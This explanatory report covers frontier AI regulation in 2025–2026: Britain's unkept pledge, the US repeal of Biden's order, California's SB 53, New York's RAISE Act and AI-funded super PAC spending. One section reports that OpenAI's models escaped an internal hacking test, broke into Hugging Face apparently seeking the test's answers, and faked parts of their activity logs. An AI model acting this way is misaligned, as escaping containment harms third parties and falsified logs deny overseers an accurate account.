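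Expected opposition from AI companies has also become a weaker reason for delay. Burnham told the committee that people in the companies had begun to say that intervention was needed. Ministers can no longer assume that every company would oppose a British law with penalties, although the companies' support for global principles does not mean they would accept one.

### What is binding in Britain

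No British law specifically requires a company to test a frontier model for catastrophic risks, show the results to the government or wait for permission before releasing it. Like other businesses, AI companies must obey data protection, equality and consumer law, along with any rules for the sectors where their models are used. A company can be punished under those laws for misusing personal data or misleading customers, but they don't limit how dangerous a model may be.

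| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires of frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection, equality and consumer law | Binding | General duties, with none specific to frontier models |
| Tests by the AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Nothing, since the government cannot compel access |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law | Nothing yet |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal | Nothing |

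Voluntary testing still has some value. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in October that the institute had more than 100 technical specialists and was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) also described weeks of work with AI companies and the US government to "retain access" to models before release. With a legal right to access, the government would not have had to negotiate for it.

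The institute has money, but funding does not give it the power to act on what it finds. The latest Budget provided another £500 million, to be shared among testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the most likely near-term source of binding duties. It would tighten security rules for services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centers and require organizations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Narayan said in October that the government was also considering how to use the bill against loss-of-control risks. A few days later, according to Smith, the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies, require tests and impose sanctions. An AI developer could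 fall under the bill if, for example, an energy company relied on its model.

Smith opposes the clause and reads it broadly. Even on that reading, it would cover a developer if an essential service depended on its model, whereas Labour had promised to regulate developers of powerful models. A company could presumably train a very dangerous model before any energy company or hospital used it. Burnham acknowledged that the bill does not fully address the wider challenges of AI.

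Smith also complained that the government had introduced the clause quietly and late, leaving little time for scrutiny. Culpepper's research suggests that rules made this way would favor business, yet this clause would give the government more power over AI companies. The companies may still win favorable terms in the detailed regulations, which few people will be watching.

### What the American repeal removed

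Biden signed the executive order on October 30, 2023. It covered civil rights, privacy, the government's own use of AI and many other subjects. Its most important provision for catastrophic risk required developers of "dual-use foundation models" (powerful general-purpose models that could also pose serious security threats) to give the government their safety test results and other information, as Defense One (2024) reported. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense.

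The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of tests in which people tried to make it behave dangerously. The order did not require models to pass those tests or give the government a general power to stop a release. It still went further than Britain did, because companies were required to report.

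The Republican platform did not object specifically to any of this. It said the order held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. Republican delegates adopted the platform on July 15, 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. A voter could have supported the repeal because they disliked politically biased chatbots, without knowing that it would also end the safety reports.

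Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, along with dozens of Biden's other actions, and signed a replacement on January 23. Eric Gastfriend of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted in Fortune (2025), said federal agencies had already frozen work on Biden's AI policies by then. He called the new order a "placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy. *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (AGORA, 2025) directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy.

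Some of Biden's policy survived in another form. In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced the rules for federal agencies' use of AI but kept chief AI officers and minimum safeguards for high-impact uses. In June, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which continued to test models under voluntary agreements with companies. Revoking the order also did not automatically cancel a final rule that health regulators had issued against discrimination by AI systems. The compulsory safety reports did not survive, and in 2026 the administration sought early access to frontier models through a framework it called voluntary.

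### Why the repeal was easier

An executive order tells federal agencies how to use powers that the law already gives them. A new president can revoke it without a vote in Congress. To end the reports, the government only had to stop using the Defense Production Act to require them, and the act itself could stay in force. Relying on existing powers had also let Biden introduce the requirement quickly. A law passed by Congress would have taken much longer, but Trump could not have removed it alone.

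British ministers can impose new duties on companies only if an act of Parliament gives them the power. This limit goes back to the Case of Proclamations in 1610, when judges ruled that the king could not create new offenses without Parliament. Regulating frontier AI therefore required a new bill. Officials would have to decide which models it covered, what companies must do and who would enforce it. Ministers would then need to find time for it in both houses of Parliament, in competition with other departments' bills.

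Labour had a majority of more than 170 seats in the House of Commons and could probably have passed a short bill in 2024 if ministers had made it a priority. But Kyle's department had to attract AI investment as well as regulate AI. The government later reorganized responsibility for AI. By the autumn of 2026, a merged business and trade department was responsible for science, while Narayan's statement on AI policy came from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. Such changes can slow a bill because new ministers and officials have to settle old questions again.

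Inaction would also have had different consequences for the two parties. Biden's order would have stayed in force if Trump had done nothing, and Republicans who wanted it gone could have kept pointing to it. Labour's inaction left companies to carry on as before. The people the promised rules would have protected lost nothing they already had, and most had probably never heard of the pledge.

### How often parties keep their promises

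Britain's delay is unusual for a governing party's promise. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017) studied more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries, including Britain and the United States. They counted only pledges specific enough to check, and judged whether governments had fulfilled each one fully, partly or not at all. Many governing parties were highly likely to keep their pledges. Parties that governed alone had the best records, while parties in coalitions did better if they led the government or if a partner had made a similar pledge.

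Labour and the Republicans each governed alone and controlled the legislature, so the study's findings would have suggested that either promise was likely to be kept. The repeal clearly counts as a kept promise by the study's standards. Labour's promise is harder to score before the end of the Parliament. A duty on AI companies in the cyber bill might count as partial fulfillment, but a nonbinding compact should not, because the manifesto promised binding regulation.

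The study offers less evidence on how much a kept promise achieves. Labour can claim, for example, to have largely kept the pledge in the other half of its sentence, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create sexually explicit deepfakes of adults without their consent. The ban deals with a harm that already had identifiable victims, and it applies mainly to the people who make the images. A simple count would score the sentence as one pledge kept out of two, even though the unkept pledge was the one about the most powerful models.

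## The authors of two state AI safety laws run for Congress

California and New York imposed legal duties on frontier AI companies while Britain waited for a bill and Washington dropped compulsory safety reports. Their governors signed the laws in 2025, before AI was a major campaign issue. The legislators who wrote the laws ran for the US House in 2026. Scott Wiener won a seat in San Francisco, and Alex Bores lost a primary in Manhattan, where rival groups funded by the AI industry had spent more than $20 million to defeat or elect him.

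### A veto, then a narrower law

Wiener, a California state senator, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required companies to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year and keep a way to shut their models down. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, while Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version.

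Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Smaller models can be dangerous, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only the largest models, so this objection cannot fully explain the veto. The two bills differed more in what they required, as SB 53 has no compulsory audits or shutdown requirement. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. It passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

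The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same general threshold as in Biden's executive order. Most of its duties fall only on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), large developers must:

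- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model;
- report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
- regularly send that office summaries of any assessments of the risks from models they use internally.

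The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The maximum penalty is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion a year.

SB 53 meets the first test of a lasting policy because it binds companies, and it addresses catastrophic risk directly. But each company writes its own safety plan and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston's watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of the first known violation of the law. He told Fortune (2026) that the law basically requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

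### An AI break-in that California did not have to hear about

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. The models were apparently looking for the test's answers. About 700 AI agents joined the attack, Mission Local reported, and agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

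At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Most of the law's categories of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt. However, the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it does not count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test that OpenAI was running. That reading is debatable, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception.

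Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Nobody can know whether it would have prevented the break-in, and a yearly audit could easily have missed the software flaw the models exploited. Compulsory audits might have made more difference afterward. The research groups METR and Redwood Research could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it. OpenAI limited their inquiry to an 18-day period, although it had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. An auditor with a legal right of access could have refused those terms.

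Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies obey SB 53, because the incident reports and the assessments of internal use are exempt from public records requests. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, at the August hearing. The Office of Emergency Services is due to send the legislature its first anonymized summary of incidents on January 1, 2027.

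There is little public evidence of enforcement so far. In its February complaint, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own plan required. OpenAI denied the allegation. The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack. He was also adding in-house AI expertise, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). But the cases he discussed there concerned sexual images and chatbots that endanger young people, so the added expertise may not lead to much work on catastrophic risk.

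GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. Its authors include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group whose recommendations shaped the law. Even they conclude that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

The summer's incidents led to action that two years of argument about hypothetical dangers had not produced. OpenAI's leaders called for a stronger SB 53. In September, Newsom told state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). But he leaves office in January 2027, and his successor could drop that order much more easily than repeal SB 53.

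### How New York's law changed after it passed

Bores, a state assemblyman and former software engineer, wrote New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

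Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, but only after legislators agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The replacement text, which she signed on March 27, 2026, follows SB 53 closely. It drops the ban on risky releases, cuts penalties to a tenth of their original size, and defines large developers by revenue, as California does. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the revenue definition narrowed the group facing the heaviest duties.

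| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How officials can add duties | The legislature must change the law | The new office can issue rules |
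| Fees on developers to pay for oversight | No | Yes |

The last two rows are important for enforcement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to register with the new office and share the cost of running it, so its funding does not depend entirely on the state budget. The office can also require more information from companies after an incident, as Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Hochul's changes removed the bill's toughest restriction but left New York with better enforcement tools than California has. Those tools are untested because the law is not yet in force.

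Both laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so a 2027 repeat of the Hugging Face hack might not trigger New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, for the same reason the original didn't trigger California's 15-day one. New York's new office could try to close the gap with its rules, while California would need another bill. Congress could also override both laws. Eight days before Hochul signed New York's law, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

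### What $27 million bought in Manhattan

Bores entered the race for New York's 12th congressional district in the fall of 2025, after Representative Jerry Nadler decided to retire. The seat is safely Democratic, so the June 23, 2026 primary effectively decided who would hold it. Bores became the top target of Leading the Future, a super PAC network funded by investors and executives with ties to OpenAI. Public First, a rival network with ties to Anthropic, supported him.

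Published totals for their spending differ because they count different groups. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that these two networks spent $50.7 million on all primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) counted every super PAC that supported AI safety rules, including some outside Public First's network. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* gives more exact figures of $19.26 million for Bores and $8.15 million against him, or $27.41 million in all.

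If Leading the Future spent the whole $8.15 million, Public First's share of the $21.3 million was about $13.2 million. That leaves roughly $6.1 million from other groups that backed Bores. Fortune (2026) reported that the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, an investor in Anthropic, had pledged $3.5 million of his own money, which may account for more than half of that $6.1 million.

By either count, groups with an interest in AI spent much more to elect Bores than to defeat him. Lasher had help from a different source, a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg, which spent $10 million promoting him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. That spending and the attacks on Bores total about $18 million, close to the $19 million spent in support of Bores.

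Many of the ads had little to do with AI safety. Leading the Future attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, a data company whose software US immigration authorities use. The attack suited a Democratic primary, where immigration enforcement under Trump was deeply unpopular, even though one of Palantir's founders, Joe Lonsdale, is among the network's donors. The group had $8 million to spend on any message, and would presumably have campaigned against the RAISE Act if it had thought the law would lose Bores votes.

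Lasher won 39.1% to 35%, a margin of about 5,000 votes. That works out to roughly 120,000 votes in total, so AI groups spent more than $200 per vote cast in the primary.

Lasher, the winner, was not an ally of Leading the Future. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act in the state Assembly and supported a data center moratorium, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Rogelberg reports that Lasher promised on election night that neither of the two big AI companies would guide his decisions on protecting children, jobs and the environment. Those are the popular worries about AI, but they don't include catastrophic risk, which the RAISE Act is mostly about.

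Both leading candidates supported the law, so voters could not use the primary to reject it. In Wlezien's model of issue voting, a position that both candidates share does not affect how people choose between them. Bores's defeat is therefore poor evidence that Manhattan Democrats disliked AI regulation, just as a victory would have been poor evidence that they had voted for it.

### Wiener's easier test

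In San Francisco, Wiener ran against Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, for the seat Nancy Pelosi was giving up. He emphasized AI safety more as the summer's incidents came to light. On September 3 he joined Bores and other lawmakers in calling for frontier companies to slow down, but he did not propose a full pause. Mission Local reported that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI supported his campaign with hundreds of thousands of dollars.

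Wiener's victory shows that a candidate can write two of the country's best-known AI safety bills and still reach Congress, but not that such a candidate can survive an attack like the one on Bores. Rogelberg wrote in late June that the Manhattan primary was the only race in the country so far in which both sides of the AI industry had fought each other. Many of Wiener's voters may also have had in mind his long record on housing and other local issues.

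### Did the attacks hurt Bores or make him famous?

Three explanations of the Manhattan result circulated afterward: the industry had made an example of Bores, its attacks had helped him, or local politics had decided the race. These explanations are compatible because they concern different questions. Local politics could have decided who won, the attacks could have raised Bores's share of the vote, and legislators elsewhere could still have concluded that AI bills were dangerous to their careers.

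The local explanation needs the fewest assumptions. Nadler had chosen Lasher as his successor, the city's Democratic establishment supported him, and Bloomberg funded his advertising. Rogelberg reports that Lasher was expected to beat Bores. The field also included Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a lawyer and well-known critic of Trump. With so many candidates, small changes in who ran could have affected the result more than any ad about Palantir.

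Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, argued that the attacks had backfired. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of a seat. The timing gives this some support. Attack ads began in December, but Bores bought no ads of his own in New York until May 11, according to AIChief's summary of a report in The Verge. Ten days later, an Emerson College poll had him level with Lasher.

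But little-known candidates often rise in the polls as a primary approaches, and groups supporting Bores spent $19 million. In his comparison, Calvin attributes whatever that money achieved to the backlash. Some of the money might never have arrived without the attacks, so the attacks could have helped Bores even if they angered no voters.

Weekly polls matched to the dates of ads would help separate these effects. If Bores's support rose after attacks that drew news coverage, but before his allies spent much, that would favor Calvin's account. Researchers could also ask Lasher's voters what they had heard about Bores and when they chose Lasher. If most had chosen Lasher early because of his endorsements or experience, the attacks probably weren't why Bores lost. This evidence wouldn't show whether the race frightened other politicians.

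### Whether other legislators took fright

Bores warned during the campaign that the spending would deter state lawmakers and members of Congress from regulating AI. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to send signals. Leading the Future signaled that it would target politicians who pushed AI rules without the industry's input, and Public First signaled that it would support them.

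Leading the Future could not repeat this campaign everywhere. NOTUS reported that it had $50 million on hand, enough for about six more campaigns of the same size, while the United States has more than 7,000 state legislators. The threat of another campaign depends on legislators overestimating the chance that they will be next. In the Manhattan race, the $8 million attack attracted $19 million in help for its target, but legislators in other states can't assume that Anthropic's allies would help them too.

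According to Gizmodo, Bores claimed in an op-ed that Democratic leaders were telling candidates in competitive races not to talk about AI. He had an obvious interest in saying so. Leaders could also have given that advice without fearing super PACs, because AI ranked only 29th among 39 issues in research Rogelberg cites from the polling firm Blue Rose.

Most of the public evidence suggests the opposite. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, had faced White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against AI money, won his state Senate primary on the day Bores lost, and promised to keep working on AI. By October, Illinois had joined California and New York in enacting a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In December, California lawmakers proposed placing independent safety auditors inside the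 leading AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). The proposal would go further than SB 53 and revive a version of the outside scrutiny that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

These cases show that the Manhattan race didn't scare off every legislator, but they can't show how many became more cautious. A lawmaker who quietly abandons a bill leaves no public record, and one who removes the audits from a draft before introducing it may still count as a sponsor. Illinois is also weaker evidence than it looks, because its legislature usually finishes its main session in May. Members had probably voted before Bores lost, though well after the attacks on him began.

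The summer's AI incidents make the comparison even harder, because they gave legislators a new reason to act just after the primary had given them a reason to hesitate. Even if the number of AI safety bills doubles in 2027, it might have tripled without the attacks on Bores.

Researchers could get around this by comparing legislators with different ambitions. Most state legislatures begin their 2027 sessions in January, and researchers could then count sponsors of frontier AI bills in two groups, members who are preparing to run for Congress and members who plan to stay where they are. The incidents should have affected both groups, but the fate of Bores is mainly a warning to the first. If, for example, sponsorship rose from 4% to 10% among members who are staying but only from 4% to 5% among those preparing to run, that gap would be much better evidence of deterrence than a change in the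 total, particularly if it were widest where Leading the Future had already spent money. Researchers would also have to read the bills, since an ambitious legislator might respond to the threat by sponsoring one that requires very little.

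## AI money in the 2026 general election

According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores in one June primary but only about $10 million on the whole general election. Most of the $10 million went to safe seats. Republicans it supported lost close races in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina. Among the candidates supported by its main rival, Public First, the Democrats won and most of the Republicans lost. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates over their records on AI, and all of their general election targets lost.

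The AI industry's apparent defeat in these results probably owes much to the Democrats' wider success. Democrats won control of Congress in the same election, as Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, and a group that had supported or attacked the same candidates over an unrelated issue would probably have had a similar record.

### What the groups wanted

Leading the Future's biggest donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation under a single national standard, which would require a federal law that preempts, or overrides, state laws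 such as California's SB 53. The network supports Democrats through one super PAC, Think Big, and Republicans through another, American Mission.

Its method comes from Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry. As Sledge describes the model, a network raises a very large fund, attacks candidates who want stricter rules, and supports allies and potential allies in both parties. Legislators who fear the fund may change their votes before the network spends anything on their races, so the network benefits from a reputation for winning.

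Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), its supporters believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic, that frontier companies need binding rules soon, and that both parties have to take up the issue. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers gave to the network's super PACs, Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats) and Defending Our Values (for Republicans). Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the donation on elections, but a donation that covers salaries and lobbying frees other donors' money for ads.

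Guardrails Alliance gets its support from AI industry employees and two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Tomorrow Together's leaders are Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. Gage writes that both groups object mainly to who controls AI and want to make the AI industry's help a liability for candidates.

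They also talk about AI in their ads, while the two richer networks mostly avoid the subject, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one ad that praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Such ads may help elect a friendly candidate, but they don't give that candidate a mandate on AI.

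Candidates cannot turn down a super PAC's support, because super PACs decide for themselves whom to support and are not allowed to coordinate with campaigns. A politician who thinks an AI group's support will lose them votes can only disown it, and by then an opponent may have used it in an ad.

### Who won and who lost

The table shows seven races in which AI groups spent money. The figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The vote shares are from the morning after the election.

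| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's network for Darline Graham (R), up to $4.8 million | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana's 1st District | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (R), $590,000 | Flint lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina's 1st District | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R), $509,000; Guardrails Alliance against Buckhout, $612,000 | Buckhout lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
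| Florida's 25th District | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D), $260,000; Public First for Scott Singer (R), $857,000 | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Colorado's 8th District | Public First against Gabe Evans (R), $600,000 | Evans lost |
| Alabama's 2nd District | Public First for Rhett Marques (R), $960,000 | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (R), $274,000 | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

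Gage writes that the Leading the Future network lost every competitive general election race it entered. That count of three races excludes Moskowitz's 5.1-point win in Florida, which was closer than Flint's 5.8-point loss. If the Florida race counts as competitive, the network won one race in four, defeating Public First, which had spent three times as much.

Some of the money behind the losing candidates was spent in primaries they won. Leading the Future spent its $509,000 on Buckhout during the Republican primary, White reports. The group was supporting Flint in the Montana primary by April, according to Pack and Steinhauser (2026), in *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. A donor who wants AI-friendly Republicans to win nominations got that result, even though both nominees lost in November.

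The Democrats Public First supported won, including Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in San Francisco. Four of the Republicans it supported lost: Marques, Singer, and two candidates in Texas, Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer. Marques lost even though the district's new boundaries favored Republicans. Ricketts won, but Public First had helped him in the primary, and Fairshake spent $13.5 million against his opponent in the general election.

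Guardrails Alliance targeted five candidates in the general election, and Tomorrow Together targeted six. Both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they had ten targets between them, all of whom lost. Nine were Republicans, and the other was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California.

The result most relevant to catastrophic risk came in Michigan, where Guardrails supported the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed for the Senate. El-Sayed called for a new federal agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He won even though a conservative pro-AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, spent just over $1 million supporting his opponent. But Curi notes that El-Sayed had explicitly tied AI to jobs and affordability. Many of his voters may have cared only about that part of his message.

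### "Data Center Darline"

The AI industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other close general election race. Darline Graham, a Republican senator, first had to win a special primary for her party's nomination, which went to an August runoff against Representative Ralph Norman. MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, spent $827,000 on Graham at the end of the runoff, according to ABC News' *MAGA Inc. spends $827,000 to back Darline Graham on final day* (2026). Leading the Future's network also supported her.

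Graham won the nomination, but her general election opponent, a doctor named Annie Andrews, used Graham's remarks about data centers against her. By late September, Andrews's campaign had a website called *Data Center Darline* (2026). It quoted Graham as saying "We have to have data centers", citing a Republican primary debate. It also accused her of backing nearly $70 billion in tax breaks for data centers, which it said would raise South Carolina families' electricity and water bills.

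The website offered the AI industry's support as the explanation. It said a pro-AI super PAC had spent more than $1.1 million on Graham and named Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz among the donors. It also cited a local example, a $2.8 billion computing center in Spartanburg that residents were fighting in court. According to Newsweek, Andrews's ads portrayed Graham as Trump's puppet and as more interested in data centers than in the cost of living.

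On October 22, with the race close in the polls, Graham held a news conference in Columbia and accused Andrews of misleading voters, according to WSOC-TV's *South Carolina Senate race heats up over campaign advertisement disputes* (2026). Republican groups were worried enough to send more money. A super PAC put $5 million into the race as Trump stepped up his own attacks on Andrews, according to CBS News' *GOP super PAC pours $5 million into Darline Graham's South Carolina Senate* (2026). AI money was therefore only part of Graham's outside support.

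Andrews won by 4.4 points. The attack had combined data centers, household bills, technology billionaires and Trump, so the result doesn't show which of them persuaded voters. Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas, Iowa, Texas and Ohio. In Kansas, AI groups had spent only $81,000 on the Republican, so Democrats were able to win a Republican state without a large AI donation to campaign against.

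Andrews did what Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together recommend, although Graham was not on either group's list of targets. Nothing on the website concerned the safety of AI models. WSOC-TV's *Data center debate continues following Andrews’ victory in South Carolina* (2026) described the argument over data centers as far from settled, and her voters will expect her to continue it.

Published figures for what AI groups spent on Graham run from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Gage takes the lowest figure from a tracker of federal filings run by the publication Transformer. White gives nearly $4.1 million for the runoff and the general election, and Newsweek gives $4.5 million. Sataua reports $4,801,981 for the whole cycle from American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centers.

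These counts probably differ in which groups and how many late filings they include, and in whether they cover the first round of the primary. Reports due on December 3 should settle the amount. Super PACs cannot give money to candidates, so none of this money went through Graham's campaign, although Newsweek wrote that she took it in.

### Why the totals for the cycle differ

Transformer's tracker showed that AI super PACs had spent $72.3 million as of November 6, with $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, puts the total at $79 million. Bloomberg reported $110 million, and Public First claimed to have spent more than $63 million by itself.

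Public First's claim is $18.6 million higher than Transformer's total for all the groups on Public First's side. Transformer's tracker counts only independent expenditures, which support or oppose particular candidates for federal office. It leaves out lobbying, salaries, state elections and ads that promote a policy without asking for a vote. Public First's figure presumably includes some of these.

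Replacing Transformer's $44.4 million with Public First's own figure gives a total of about $91 million. Spending by Public First's allies and uncounted spending on Leading the Future's side could plausibly make up the rest of Bloomberg's $110 million.

Leading the Future probably also had large uncounted costs. Axios reported that it had raised over $100 million by June, and it finished with just over $20 million. The difference of about $80 million is nearly three times what the tracker shows for its whole side, though some of the $100 million may have been unpaid pledges.

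Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors had donated more than $180 million by late September. This much larger figure includes money that the groups had not spent.

The $72.3 million is the best of these figures for judging an effect on federal races. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) counted almost $4 billion in outside spending on House and Senate races, so AI super PACs accounted for less than 2% of it. Elon Musk alone contributed more than $400 million.

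### What a win rate can prove in a wave election

Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and almost everyone who funded Republicans in close races did badly. PaidForPolitics found that SLF, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, spent $345 million, only 3% of it on the winning side. Its Democratic counterpart, WinSenate, spent $282 million, all of it on the winning side. Neither group chose its races because of AI.

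If every Republican in a close race had a 90% chance of losing, whatever AI groups did, Leading the Future's three Republicans would all lose 73% of the time (0.9³), and the nine attacked by Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together would all lose 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Both figures treat the races as independent. In a wave election, the same national mood affects every race, which makes it more likely that all the candidates in each group lose.

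Gomez's defeat is harder to attribute to the wave because Gomez was a Democrat. It deserves a closer look than the other ten results, but many local factors can decide a single House race.

Safe seats distort win rates in the opposite direction. A Fairshake spokesman said the crypto network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the network had won all 74 races where its candidate was favored, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. AI super PACs also preferred safe seats. According to Sledge, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

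Spending on a candidate who is certain to win cannot change the result, but it may earn the candidate's goodwill. Researchers could test this by comparing the preemption votes of members Leading the Future helped with those of similar members it did not help. If the members it helped vote for preemption more often than their earlier records would predict, the network benefited from its November spending in a way that its record in close races does not measure.

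Newsweek counted 13 "AI boosters" among 15 defeated House Republicans, but the significance of that count depends on how common boosters were in the party. If 80% of House Republicans were boosters, a random group of 15 would include at least 13 boosters about 40% of the time. If only half were, that would happen about 0.4% of the time. The party's average score on data centers leaned toward the booster end, so boosters were probably common.

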